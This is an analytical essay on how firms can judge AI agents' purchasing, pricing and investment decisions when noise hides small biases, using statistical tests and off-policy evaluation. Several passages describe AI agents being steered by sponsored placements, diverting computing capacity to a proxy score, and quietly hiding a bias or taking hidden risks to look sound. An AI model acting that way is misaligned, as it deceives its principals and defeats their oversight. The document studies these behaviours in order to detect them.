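# Judging AI business decisions after the fact when luck blurs the results

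## Why results alone are a poor guide to delegated decisions

A delegated decision is a purchase, price or investment that an AI agent decides on without a person approving it first. Firms usually judge these decisions by what the goods cost, how much the product earned or what the portfolio returned. But these results also depend on events that nobody at the firm chose or could foresee, so good decisions can have bad results and vice versa. The problem is worst when decisions are only slightly wrong, because small errors and ordinary luck have almost the same effect on the results.

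Suppose a manufacturer's AI agent buys routine supplies, such as cardboard and spare parts, at about $10,000 an order. For each order, the firm can estimate a fair benchmark, which is the average price a careful buyer would pay for those goods that day. The prices the agent pays vary around this benchmark because of events such as a supplier clearing a full warehouse or a strike closing a port. The standard deviation is 15%, so about two in three orders fall within 15% of the benchmark. The firm suspects that the agent favors one supplier, Supplier A, and that this raises the price it pays by 1% on average, or $100 an order.

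If the scatter follows a bell curve, a sound agent pays more than the benchmark on 50% of its orders and the biased agent on 52.7%. An order that comes in 20% above the benchmark is only about 9% more likely with the biased agent than with the sound one, so a manager who started at even odds should now put the probability that the agent is biased at 52%. If the order had instead come in 20% below the benchmark, that probability should be 48%. Many orders together give stronger evidence than one, and the number the firm needs depends on the ratio of the scatter (15%) to the bias (1%).

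### Decision quality, noise and confounding

Decision quality is how good a choice was given what the agent could know when it made it, whatever happened afterwards. Helzner (2026), in *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty*, gives an example from insurance, where a system has to send each claim either to ordinary handling or to a specialist. A claim that looks routine on all the available evidence may still grow expensive, and a claim that the system sent the wrong way may settle quietly. A firm that grades the system by how claims ended will mark some poor choices as correct because nothing happened to punish them. (People make the same mistake when they review decisions by hand, a habit that psychologists call outcome bias.)

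A decision is corrupted when an error, an outside influence or a different goal pulls it away from the firm's interest. A corrupted decision can still cost no more than the benchmark, for example if the agent picks Supplier A for a bad reason in a week when Supplier A happens to be cheap.

Noise and confounding both obscure the quality of a decision, and they call for different remedies. Noise is variation in results that the decision-maker did not cause and could not foresee, like the port strike. Confounding occurs when a factor affects both the choice and its result, so that the firm wrongly credits or blames the choice for that factor's effect. If Supplier A has a depot near the factory, for example, the agent may send it the rush orders, which cost more from any supplier. Supplier A will then look expensive and the agent will look biased, although every choice was sound. Confounding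 can also hide a real problem. If the agent gives Supplier A the large, simple orders on which any buyer gets a good price, a real 1% premium can disappear from the averages. Averaging over more orders reduces noise but not confounding, so even ten thousand confounded orders would give the firm a precise but wrong answer.

It is hard to judge an agent by comparing its results with those of the human buyer it replaced. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) points out that a more capable agent also meets different problems from the ones its principal (the person or firm it acts for) would have met, so the principal has to compare performance across two different mixes of problems. For example, an agent that can read five hundred catalogues overnight may take on awkward orders that the old buyer would have passed to a wholesaler. The average price it pays could rise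 for that reason alone.

The firm wants to judge the agent's policy, which is the rule that gives the probability of each possible choice in each situation. When three suppliers send near-identical quotes for a routine order, a sound policy might pick each a third of the time, while a corrupted policy might pick Supplier A half the time. A reviewer who looked at the purchases from Supplier A one by one would still find each of them defensible.

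To work out what that policy cost, the firm also needs the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. The firm has only one invoice per order. Supplier B's quote is a partial substitute, but it does not show whether the delivery would have been late or whether the agent could have negotiated a discount. Many firms keep only a track record, which is the series of past results without the decisions and reasons behind them. An example is a spreadsheet of prices paid against benchmarks. It leaves out the rejected quotes and does not mark which orders were urgent, so nobody can use it to work out what the policy was or what another choice would have cost.

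Researchers who test agents in artificial markets can avoid all this because they write the formula that determines the best action. A firm has no such formula for its own market. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) built purchasing and pricing tasks and hid the formula from the agent. They could then score a purchase plan as a fraction of the best plan the budget allowed.

### Sources of corruption and their traces in the accounts

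The simplest source is a coding error. Suppose the software that compares quotes leaves out Supplier A's delivery charge. Supplier A then wins orders it should lose, and the extra cost is recorded under freight, where a manager watching the price of cardboard will not look. The error starts the day the faulty code goes live and recurs on every order of the same kind, so an engineer who reruns an old order has a good chance of finding it.

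A change to an agent's settings shows up in the accounts as a sudden shift. For example, if someone raises the weight the agent gives to fast delivery, or adds Supplier A to a preferred list, the average price is slightly higher from that date. The accounts would show the same shift if managers had openly decided to pay for speed, or if market prices had risen and the benchmark lagged behind. Only with a record of who changed what, and why, can a reviewer tell these cases apart.

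Sellers can also steer the agent, and there is good experimental evidence of this. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents shopping in nine simulated online marketplaces. It ran each task twice with the same request, products and prices, once in a neutral marketplace and once in a version that used common commercial devices such as sponsored placement, urgency cues and charges that appear late in the purchase. The agents bought the best product in 78.6% of the neutral runs and 17.3% of the steered ones. In a separate test, moving one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top of the results raised its purchases from 0 in 60 runs to 48 in 60.

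When the agents failed to choose the best product, they often bought one that met every hard requirement in the request, after looking at only a few options. A firm checking its accounts would see an invoice that matched the order, for goods that worked, at a price within the normal range. However, the figures count how often agents missed the best choice, not how much money buyers lost, which might be a few dollars or a third of the order. The marketplaces also used eight steering devices at once, always against the best product, which is probably harsher than most business purchasing.

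Information alone may shift an agent's choices. According to *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), an agent instructed to serve its user's best interest can still become misaligned once it has access to the user's private data. The paper likens this to surveillance pricing, in which sellers use customer profiles to set individual prices, and studies it with flights, health insurance and doctoral programmes. A firm might worry that an agent that has read the annual budget would spend up to it, so that spending followed the budget more closely than market prices.

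That leaves a goal that differs from the firm's. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, gives this case a simple mathematical form. The firm hands an agent a computing capacity *A*. The agent diverts an amount *b* to an unauthorised task that earns it a "proxy score", such as passing an evaluation without solving the underlying problem. It chooses *b* to maximise

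*m* · Π(*A* − *b*) + *f*(*b*),

where Π is the firm's profit, *f* is the proxy score, and *m* is the share of profit that the firm's owners can expect to keep, given the risk of a loss that hits the whole economy. Each further unit of diversion adds less to the score than the one before. An agent that diverts anything therefore stops at the point where one more unit would cost as much in expected profit as it would add to the score. This is theory, and it measures no real agent. But it explains why a misaligned agent need not do anything dramatic: one that also cares about profit can settle at a modest level of diversion, and the firm just earns somewhat less than it could have.

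In the purchasing example, the firm might rate its agent on how fast it closes orders, and Supplier A might always confirm within a minute. Closing times would improve while prices gradually rose. Pinter does not count honest work that fails, such as an unsuccessful attempt to fix a bug, as diversion, although in the accounts both look like capacity spent without a result.

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026), a legal article on when operators of automated decision systems should have to disclose how those systems work, proposes treating lopsided errors as a sign that a system serves someone else's interest. A merely clumsy purchasing agent would overpay all its suppliers about equally, whereas one that favored Supplier A would overpay mainly that supplier. The article proposes that such a pattern trigger further scrutiny, with the operator free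 to rebut it. That seems about right, because the rush orders would produce the same pattern without any favoritism.

### Why a small steady bias is harder to see than a blunder

Suppose the purchasing agent misplaces a decimal point and pays ten times the benchmark on one order, losing the firm $90,000. The price is 60 standard deviations from the benchmark, so any clerk or automatic alert will catch it. The 1% bias loses the same $90,000 over 900 orders, none of which needs to look unusual. Most financial controls, such as spending limits, alerts for odd prices and a second signature above some amount, check single transactions, so they don't detect a bias of this size.

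A steady bias can also distort the benchmark, because firms often build benchmarks from what they paid before. If the agent has favoured Supplier A for a year, last year's prices already include the extra 1%, and this year's purchases will look fair against them. If the bias was there from the agent's first day, the agent's record also has no unbiased period to compare with. Even an independent benchmark would have to be accurate to well within 1% to reveal the bias, which is hard to achieve except for standard goods.

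### Purchasing, pricing and investment

How badly all this bites depends on the kind of decision. The table gives typical conditions, and individual firms will differ.

| | Purchasing | Pricing | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | Hundreds to many thousands of orders a year | Up to millions of price changes a year | From a few positions to thousands of trades, many of which rise and fall together |
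| Size of each | Mostly small, with a few very large contracts | Tiny per sale, but one pricing rule touches every sale | Often a noticeable share of the whole portfolio |
| Delay before the result | Price known at once; defects and late deliveries appear over months | Sales known within hours or weeks; lost customers appear much later | Market value known daily; whether the reasoning was right may take years |
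| Benchmark | Rival quotes and market prices for standard goods; little for custom work | Weak, since nobody observes sales at the price not charged | Public market indexes, though luck dominates the gap between index and portfolio |

Purchasing is the easiest of the three to judge, which is one reason to use a purchasing agent as the example. Pricing offers far more decisions to judge. *AI is coming for the cheap seats on busy flight routes* (Constantin, 2026) reports that airlines already use AI to reprice seats in real time, and *Delta Will Use AI To Cut Costs* (Leff, 2026) describes Delta's plan to replace slow human decisions with constant automated ones in pricing and other areas. Having more decisions helps reduce the effect of noise. But when a seat sells for $300, the airline can't tell from the sale whether the passenger would have paid $340, and the right price keeps changing.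 In the tests by Fish and colleagues, the best purchase plan stayed the same throughout a run, while the best prices changed from period to period, so an agent that had priced well could fall behind if it kept the same prices.

Small pricing errors are also harder to detect because profit barely changes near the best price. With a straight-line demand curve and a 20% profit margin, a price 1% away from the best one reduces profit by about 0.25%.

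Investment is where results are the least reliable guide to decisions, even though it has an excellent public benchmark. An agent that holds shares in forty banks has made something close to a single bet, because bank shares tend to rise and fall together. A bias of 1% a year costs a $100 million portfolio $1 million, but that loss is hard to detect when broad share indexes commonly move by 15% or more in a year.

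### How far firms now delegate

Surveys from 2026 disagree about how much firms delegate, partly because their questions cover different things. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million. More than half said that their teams' AI can act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes with no human approval. These managers were describing what they believed was running, and the question also covered older kinds of automation. *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (PYMNTS, 2026) covers a survey of 60 technology executives at US firms with at least $1 billion in revenue. None of those firms fully allowed AI to act on its own, and most let their agents only look things up.

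Delegating business decisions to AI agents appears to be a small but growing practice. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic examined nearly a million individual actions that agents took through its models. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and sales, finance and e-commerce each made up only a few percent of the traffic. Those data end in early 2026. In November, Amazon began letting companies on its AWS Marketplace give agents a budget and authorise them in advance to buy software, according to *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026). An executive at Vanta, a compliance company, told Shao that he expects agents to take over more small, frequent purchases entirely, while humans stay involved in deals of seven figures and up. If he is right, delegation will grow fastest among decisions that are each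 too small for anyone to review.

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 52% of surveyed firms were adopting AI agents, though more than half of those were still running pilots. It also found that 55% of the surveyed firms, and 76% of large financial institutions, had difficulty measuring the value of their AI. In procurement, Zycus, which sells procurement software and so has an interest in the findings, reports that 82% of senior leaders want AI to negotiate for them, 6% have it doing so, and 23% can attribute outcomes specifically to AI. *Cost is where AI delivers the least value in procurement* (Gibson, 2026) describes a Gartner survey of 213 procurement executives, who said that AI delivers less value in purchasing costs than in other areas. AI may save little there, or it may save a percent or two that nobody can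 detect because prices vary so much.

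## How much a track record can prove

A track record of prices paid against benchmarks can reveal the purchasing agent's 1% bias only if it is long enough for luck to average out. If single prices vary around the benchmark with standard deviation *s* and the orders are independent, the average over *n* orders varies with standard deviation *s*/√*n*. With *s* at 15%, luck alone moves the average by about 1.5% over 100 orders and 0.5% over 900 orders.

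At the customary 5% level, the firm raises an alarm if the average lies more than 1.96 of these standard deviations from the benchmark in either direction. A sound agent triggers the alarm 5% of the time. The test's statistical power is the chance that it detects a bias of a given size when the bias is there. An agent with bias *d* has averages that vary around *d* instead of zero, and 80% of them cross the alarm line if *d* lies 0.84 standard deviations beyond it. For 80% power the firm therefore needs

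*d* = (1.96 + 0.84) · *s*/√*n*, which gives *n* = (2.80 · *s*/*d*)².

For the purchasing agent, *s*/*d* is 15, so *n* is about 1,770 orders. After 900 orders, the bias has already cost $90,000, but the same test would detect it only 52% of the time.

This calculation assumes the firm knows the benchmark exactly. If the firm instead compares the agent's orders with a human buyer's, luck affects both averages, and it needs about 3,530 orders from each.

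| Bias | Orders needed for 80% power | Extra cost by then, at $10,000 an order |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71 | $35,000 |
| 2% | 440 | $88,000 |
| 1% | 1,770 | $177,000 |
| 0.5% | 7,060 | $353,000 |
| 0.25% | 28,300 | $706,000 |

Halving the bias quadruples the number of orders needed to detect it but only halves the loss on each, so the firm loses twice as much before it has a good chance of noticing. A very small bias can therefore cost more in total than a moderate one, because it lasts longer.

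Real orders also aren't fully independent. Suppose 1% of the variance in prices comes from something that affects every order alike, such as an error in the benchmark. That shared part has a standard deviation of 1.5% and doesn't average out, so the firm couldn't reliably detect a 1% bias no matter how many orders it examined.

### Decades of investment returns

For investments, the usual measure is the excess return, which is the portfolio's return minus that of an index. Suppose it averages *m* a year and varies from year to year with standard deviation *v*. Dividing the average by its own standard deviation gives the *t*-statistic, which after *T* years should be about

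*t* = (*m*/*v*) · √*T*.

Analysts usually want *t* to reach 2, which is close to the 1.96 above. They call *m*/*v* the information ratio. The documentation for *cusumActMgr*, a program for monitoring fund managers, describes a ratio of 0.5 over five years or more as exceptional. Even for a manager that good, *t* takes 16 years to reach 2 on average, and about half of such managers would still fall short through bad luck. For 80% power, the record must cover about 31 years.

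An agent that trails its index by 1% a year on a $100 million portfolio is even harder to detect. If the gap between the portfolio and the index varies by 5% a year, the ratio is 0.2 in size and *t* takes 100 years to reach 2. Daily figures don't shorten the wait. A year has about 250 trading days, but the ratio for a single day is smaller by a factor of √250, so *t* comes out the same.

### Rare corruption and the worst of many agents

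When corruption is rare, most of the agents a test flags may be sound. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 purchasing agents, ten of which have the 1% bias, and tests each one on 1,770 orders. The test flags eight of the ten biased agents and about 50 of the 990 sound ones. About half of those 50 are flagged for paying unusually little. If the firm ignores them, about 33 flagged agents seem to overpay, of which only eight (24%) are biased.

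Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds. The odds that an agent is biased start at 1 to 99. An alarm for overpaying is 32 times as likely from a biased agent as from a sound one (80% against 2.5%), so it raises the odds to 32 to 99. The firm can also update the odds after every order. Each order from a biased agent raises the logarithm of the odds by *d*²/2*s*² on average, or 1/450. A firm that starts at 1 in 100 would need about 3,400 orders to reach 95% certainty, while one that starts at even odds would need about 1,300. A good specific reason for suspicion, such as a tip-off about Supplier A, can therefore greatly reduce the number of orders needed.

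Another mistake is to pick the best or worst agent after seeing the results. Suppose the firm has 100 sound agents with 900 orders each. By luck alone, the worst will appear to overpay by about 1.25%, and the best will appear to save about as much. Both figures are larger than the bias the firm is looking for. The firm would gain nothing by retiring the worst agent and copying the settings of the best.

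The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 100 agents, the firm would test each at 0.05% instead of 5%, and would then need about 4,200 orders from each agent for 80% power. *A Markov Test for Alpha* (Foster, Stine and Young, 2011) shows how much the correction can matter. It tests the shares of Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, for alpha, the part of a return that exposure to the market does not explain. Data from 1976 to 2010 gave a p-value of 0.00095, meaning that a share with no alpha would do at least this well less than once in a thousand times. But Berkshire was chosen because of its famous returns. If it was the best of 500 shares, the corrected p-value is 0.475, far from significant. For an AI agent, the number of tests should include every version the firm tried and dropped.

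### Checking the results as they come in

The calculations so far assume that the firm fixes the number of orders in advance and tests once. In practice a manager checks the figures every month and acts when they look bad. Each check adds another chance of a false alarm, where luck alone pushes the figures past the test's threshold. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, a 1978 paper on medical trials, tabulates the effect for tests at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false alarm is 14% with five evenly spaced checks, 19% with ten, 37% with a hundred and 53% with a thousand. If the checks continue forever, a false alarm is certain.

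Analysts can raise too many false alarms even if they wait until they seem to have enough data. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) simulated analysts who stopped only when the p-value was below 5% and a sample-size calculator, given the effect seen so far, indicated that they had enough observations. By 10,000 observations, their false-alarm rate was more than double the intended 5%.

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) developed a test for data that arrive one at a time. After each order, the firm calculates how many times more likely that price is from a biased agent than from a sound one, and adds the logarithm of this ratio to a running score. For the purchasing agent, an order priced *x* percent above the benchmark adds (*x* − 0.5)/225. The firm declares the agent biased if the score rises above 2.77, declares it sound if the score falls below −1.56, and otherwise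 waits for the next order. These limits give roughly a 5% chance of declaring a sound agent biased and an 80% chance of detecting the 1% bias.

Wald's test needs about 860 orders on average when the agent is biased and 600 when it is sound. A fixed-length test, also only for overpaying, would need 1,390. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer orders on average, whether the agent is sound or biased. However, the firm must choose in advance the size of the bias to test for. This version of the test would clear an agent with a true bias of 0.5% about 64% of the time.

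Wald's test also assumes that the agent was either biased from the start or never biased. If someone changes a setting and introduces a bias after two years of sound purchases, those purchases will have lowered the score, which delays the alarm. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) avoids this delay by resetting the score to zero whenever it would go negative. If the firm sets the alarm line so that an unbiased agent causes one false alarm per 10,000 orders on average, the CUSUM would detect a new 1% bias after roughly 1,040 orders.

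Philips, Yashchin and Stein (2003) applied the same method to fund managers. According to their abstract, which IBM Research hosts, people often claim that it takes 40 years to establish whether a portfolio beats its benchmark, whereas a CUSUM can detect in 40 months that a manager is merely matching it. This comparison overstates the CUSUM's advantage. In the version that *cusumActMgr* documents, a manager whose information ratio drops from 0.5 to zero triggers the alarm after 41 months on average, but a manager who is still good triggers a false alarm every 84 months on average. Over the 16 years that the *t*-test needs, a good manager would trigger about two false alarms. That rate may be acceptable if an alarm only prompts a closer look, but an alarm is a poor reason to fire a manager.

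A newer approach, based on e-values, gives a guarantee that holds however often the firm checks the results. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the agent is sound. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) explains e-values as a betting game. The firm starts with $1 and bets on each order that the agent is biased, at odds that would be fair if the agent were sound. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) describes the simplest bet, which multiplies the firm's money by the likelihood ratio. An order 20% above the benchmark turns $1 into $1.09, and one 20% below turns it into 91 cents.

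No choice of when to stop can make a fair game profitable on average. So if the agent is sound and the firm quits as soon as it has $20, the firm's average holding can't exceed the $1 it started with, and its chance of reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The firm can therefore check after every order and raise the alarm at $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, stress that this holds even if people stop or continue for reasons they never planned. With the 1% bias, the alarm would come after about 1,350 orders on average.

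*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) tested a method of this kind on simulated surveys with no real effect, checking after every 10 respondents from the 100th to the 2,500th. Ordinary p-values produced far too many false positives, while the new method's false positive rate stayed below 5%. The guarantee makes the method somewhat slower to reach a conclusion. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a firm can use an alarm line lower than $20 if it fixes a final date, though it may lose the protection if it continues past that date.

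### A perfect record without skill

All these calculations assume that the firm knows roughly how a sound agent's results vary, for example along a bell curve. An agent can defeat the calculations by changing how its own results vary. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) shows how, using an invented manager, Oz, who has no skill. Oz opens a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment pool, with $100 million from investors. He promises to beat one-year government bonds by at least 10 percentage points a year.

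Oz first sells binary calls, contracts that each pay the buyer $1 million if a certain event happens by the end of the year. He chooses an event with a 10% probability, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market, so each contract sells for its fair price of $100,000. He then puts all the money, including the proceeds from the contracts, into Treasury bills that pay 4%. He wants to be able to pay every buyer in full, so he sells about 111 contracts, the number *c* that satisfies 100 + 0.1*c* = *c*.

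There is a 90% chance that the event doesn't happen and Oz owes nothing. His $111.1 million has grown to $115.5 million, a return of 15.5% on the investors' money. There is a 10% chance that he pays out $111 million, which leaves the investors about $4.5 million. The average return before fees is about 4.4%, barely more than Treasury bills pay.

Oz charges the industry's usual fees of 2% of the fund each year and 20% of returns above the benchmark. After fees, his investors earn 11.2% in a good year. He has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of getting through five years without a crash, and he can expect to earn more than $19 million in that time.

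A *t*-test on five identical returns of 15.5% would show overwhelming evidence of skill. But suppose an investor initially thought Oz was equally likely to be a genius who always earned 15.5% or a fraud using this scheme. The fraud had a 59% chance of producing the same record, so the investor should now put the probability of genius at only 63%.

Foster and Young prove that the trick works for any target. Let *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₜ be the factors by which a manager wants to beat the benchmark in each of *t* years, all at least 1. A manager with no skill can produce exactly that record with probability

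1/(*x*₁ · *x*₂ · … · *x*ₜ).

To see why, suppose the fund starts a year with *w* dollars and aims to beat the benchmark by a factor of *x*. The manager picks an event with probability 1 − 1/*x* and sells *xw* contracts, each paying one dollar's worth of the benchmark investment if the event happens. At their fair price, the contracts bring in *xw* − *w*, which together with the original *w* is enough to cover them all. The manager invests the full amount in the benchmark. With probability 1/*x*, the event doesn't happen and the fund beats the benchmark by a factor of *x*. Otherwise, it loses everything. Repeating this each year and multiplying the probabilities gives the formula. The average gain over the benchmark is always zero, because the fund ends with *x* times the benchmark with probability 1/*x* and nothing otherwise. For Oz, *x* is 1/0.9.

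Modest targets are very easy to fake, as Foster and Young's figures for the chance of avoiding exposure show:

| Faked excess return per year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

More frequent reports don't change these odds, because a manager who reports daily can fake a smaller gain each day by taking a correspondingly smaller risk.

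The formula also leads to a test that this trick can't beat, the Markov test that Foster, Stine and Young proposed. An unskilled manager has at most a 5% chance of outgrowing the benchmark twenty-fold, so a fund that has done so passes at the 5% level. They tried the test on an invented fund that tracked the stock market and added 2% every six months by a bet like Oz's. The fund's ordinary *t*-statistic was 17, but its p-value on the Markov test was 0.14, too high to pass. However, a manager who really did beat the benchmark by 3% every year would need about a century to pass. Foster and colleagues recover much of the lost power by testing versions of the fund that invest with borrowed money and are insured against bankruptcy.

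The test must also use the final result if it corrects for the fund's market exposure. Foster and colleagues describe a fund that doubled its exposure to US shares from 1926 to mid-1968 and then bet against them just as heavily until 2010. The two positions cancelled out over the whole period, so the fund seemed to have no exposure to correct for. By mid-1968 it had grown 226-fold, and an analyst who tested its highest value would have credited the manager's skill for gains that came from a rising market.

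Changing the manager's pay does not screen out frauds either. Suppose the manager must put up a deposit *D* and loses it if the fund crashes. Let *X* be the factor by which the target record beats the benchmark over the whole period, and *F* the fee for achieving it. A skilled manager could invest the deposit privately and gain *D*(*X* − 1), and so will sign only if *F* > *D*(*X* − 1). The imitator earns *F* with probability 1/*X* and loses *D* otherwise, and so will sign if *F*/*X* > *D*(1 − 1/*X*). Multiplying both sides by *X* gives the skilled manager's condition. Any deposit large enough to deter the imitator also deters the skilled manager, at least if neither minds risk.

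In *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), Foster and Young conclude that no payment scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers using their return histories alone. Postponing bonuses or reclaiming them later doesn't solve this unless investors can also see the manager's positions and strategies. The result applies to payment schemes, and Foster and Young note that some performance measures resist manipulation. But a measure that takes a century to produce a result is of little use to a firm deciding whether to keep an agent.

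### What carries over to purchasing and pricing

A purchasing agent usually can't sell options, but it can save money by accepting rare risks. Suppose the manufacturer spends $9 million a year through its agent, including $90,000 to keep a backup supplier on call. Without the backup, there is a 1% chance each year of a stoppage that costs $9 million. If the agent cancels the backup, the savings would offset the 1% premium it pays Supplier A, so its total spending would look normal. It would have about a 95% chance of going five years without a stoppage that exposed it.

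The trick is more limited in purchasing than in finance. A manager can use options to choose almost any target, whereas a purchasing agent can save only what the firm was spending on precautions. The trick also requires the risk to be a single large event. If the agent instead used unreliable suppliers and each order had an independent 1-in-200 chance of never arriving, a thousand orders would produce about five failures, and the firm would probably notice.

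A pricing agent could sell fixed-price delivery contracts with no allowance for fuel costs and collect a small premium until fuel prices jumped. It could also raise prices and show higher profits for months while customers looked for alternatives. This second false success is easier to expose than Oz's. Its loss is delayed but likely, so a longer record should reveal it.

Foster and Young point out that a manager can follow such a strategy unwittingly, and an agent can also do so without setting out to deceive. If a firm tries many versions of an agent and keeps those with the best records, it may well end up with versions that take hidden risks, since these look better in most years.

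The most important assumption is that the judge sees only returns. Foster and Young compare their investors to buyers of cars whose engines are locked in black boxes. A firm can usually see more, because it can record the quotes its agent rejected, the contracts it signed and the precautions it cancelled. A reviewer who saw that the agent had cancelled a backup contract would not need to wait for a stoppage to recognize the risk.

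### The value of one more signal

Economic theory offers a general reason to collect such records. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, studied an employer who can't observe how hard a worker tries and sees only a result that also depends on luck. He concluded that further information allows a better contract if and only if it reveals something about the worker's action that the result alone does not, which is now called the informativeness principle. Even extremely noisy information can still help, provided it costs nothing to obtain and use.

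Holmström's example is a repairman who is responsible for only some of a machine's parts and whose pay depends on how long it runs before it breaks down. If the employer can find out which part failed, the best contract pays him more when it was one he wasn't responsible for. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's 2016 Nobel lecture, gives a case where extra information is useless. If taking care makes a burglary less likely but doesn't affect how much the burglars take, the size of the loss is no further evidence of how careful the owner was.

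The lecture also distinguishes information about the action itself from information about luck. For the purchasing agent, a rejected quote is evidence about the choice, while a market price index shows how much of a price rise was outside the agent's control. The agent's own explanation of its choice may be worth little. If a corrupted agent would write the same explanation as a sound one, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the explanation is no evidence either way.

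Testing which suppliers an agent chooses can require far fewer orders than testing the prices it pays. In the earlier example of three near-identical quotes, the sound agent picked Supplier A a third of the time and the corrupted one picked it half the time. A test on these choices reaches 80% power after about 65 orders, compared with 1,770 for the test on prices. It doesn't measure how much the favoritism costs, and the firm still has to rule out innocent reasons for the preference, such as Supplier A's nearby depot. But it could alert the firm to possible favoritism within weeks instead of years.

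Holmström notes that his proof doesn't show how valuable a signal is. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014), in *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting*, observe that this makes it hard to weigh better information against its cost. The proof also relies on a mathematical shortcut that considers only small changes in the worker's effort. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) replaces this shortcut with a condition that also covers large changes. The theory is about paying people who dislike risk, whereas a firm corrects an AI agent by changing its settings or replacing it. But the statistical part of the argument doesn't depend on pay, because evidence that distinguishes a sound agent from a corrupted one is useful in either case.

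Holmström suggests keeping costs down by gathering the extra information only after a bad result, or on a random sample of cases. The random sample is better for checking a slightly corrupted agent, because even with the 1% bias, 47% of the agent's orders cost less than the benchmark. A firm that investigated only expensive orders would never look at those.

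## Estimating what other decisions would have earned

Off-policy evaluation uses records of decisions made under one policy to estimate how another would have done. A firm that records its agent's choices as well as their results can use it to estimate what the same orders would have cost under a different policy. The manufacturer could estimate the cost of its agent's preference for Supplier A this way, without changing any live purchase.

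A log records only the result of the chosen action, as *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) notes. But if the agent chooses partly at random, it will sometimes have bought from Supplier B on the same kind of order, and the results of those purchases can be used to estimate what the orders that went to Supplier A would have earned with Supplier B.

For each order *i*, the log must record the context *x*ᵢ (what the agent knew), the choice *a*ᵢ, the resulting cost *y*ᵢ, and *p*(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ), the probability that the agent would make that choice in that context. The policy the firm wants to evaluate, π, always chooses Supplier B.

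### Four estimators

The direct method fits a model *r̂*(*x*, *a*) that predicts the cost of each choice in each context. It then averages the predictions for the choices that π would have made:

*V* = (1/*n*) · Σᵢ Σₐ π(*a* | *xᵢ*) · *r̂*(*xᵢ*, *a*).

A model can estimate what the rejected options would have earned, but the estimate is unbiased only if the model's predictions for those options are right on average. In purchasing, the simplest model is the rejected supplier's quote, which will be too low if that supplier usually adds charges later.

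Inverse propensity weighting uses no model of costs. It gives each order the weight

*wᵢ* = π(*aᵢ* | *xᵢ*) / *p*(*aᵢ* | *xᵢ*)

and estimates the cost as (1/*n*) · Σᵢ *wᵢyᵢ*. If the agent chose Supplier B with probability 0.2, each order from B gets a weight of 5 and each order from A gets zero. Every order had one chance in five of going to B and counts five times if it did, so on average it counts once. The estimate is therefore unbiased if the probabilities are correct and there is overlap, which means that the agent sometimes made every choice that π would make.

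The self-normalised form divides by the total weight instead of the number of orders:

*V* = Σᵢ *wᵢyᵢ* / Σᵢ *wᵢ*.

It has a small bias in short logs, which disappears as the log grows, and it is usually much less noisy.

The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and uses the weighted orders to correct the model's errors:

*V* = (1/*n*) · Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(*a* | *xᵢ*) · *r̂*(*xᵢ*, *a*) + *wᵢ* · (*yᵢ* − *r̂*(*xᵢ*, *aᵢ*)) ].

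The second part cancels the model's bias on average if the probabilities are correct, and it averages zero if the model is correct, even when the probabilities are wrong. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) proposes the estimator because weighting alone tends to have little bias but high variance, and subtracting a decent prediction from each cost removes much of that variance.

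*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) points out that neither weighting nor the doubly robust estimator stays unbiased if the analyst derived π from the same orders used to evaluate it. A firm that searches its log for the cheapest policy and then estimates that policy's cost from the same log will get an estimate that is biased low. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* (2021) shows that the doubly robust estimate remains unbiased even if the agent learns as it goes, provided that the choice probabilities and the cost model for each order depend only on earlier orders.

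### A worked example

Suppose the agent handled 1,000 similar orders, each with a benchmark of $10,000, and chose Supplier A with probability 0.8 and Supplier B with probability 0.2. By chance, 210 of the orders went to B, at an average cost of $9,900. The table estimates what it would have cost to buy everything from B, using the benchmark as the cost model.

| Estimator | Calculation | Cost per order |
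|---|---|---|
| Direct method | the benchmark itself | $10,000 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 210 × 5 × 9,900 / 1,000 | $10,395 |
| Self-normalised | 210 × 5 × 9,900 / (210 × 5) | $9,900 |
| Doubly robust | 10,000 + 210 × 5 × (9,900 − 10,000) / 1,000 | $9,895 |

Plain weighting gives a figure almost $500 above the next two only because ten more orders than expected went to B. A surplus of that size is ordinary luck and has nothing to do with B's prices.

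The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted orders that would give about the same precision:

(Σᵢ *wᵢ*)² / Σᵢ *wᵢ*².

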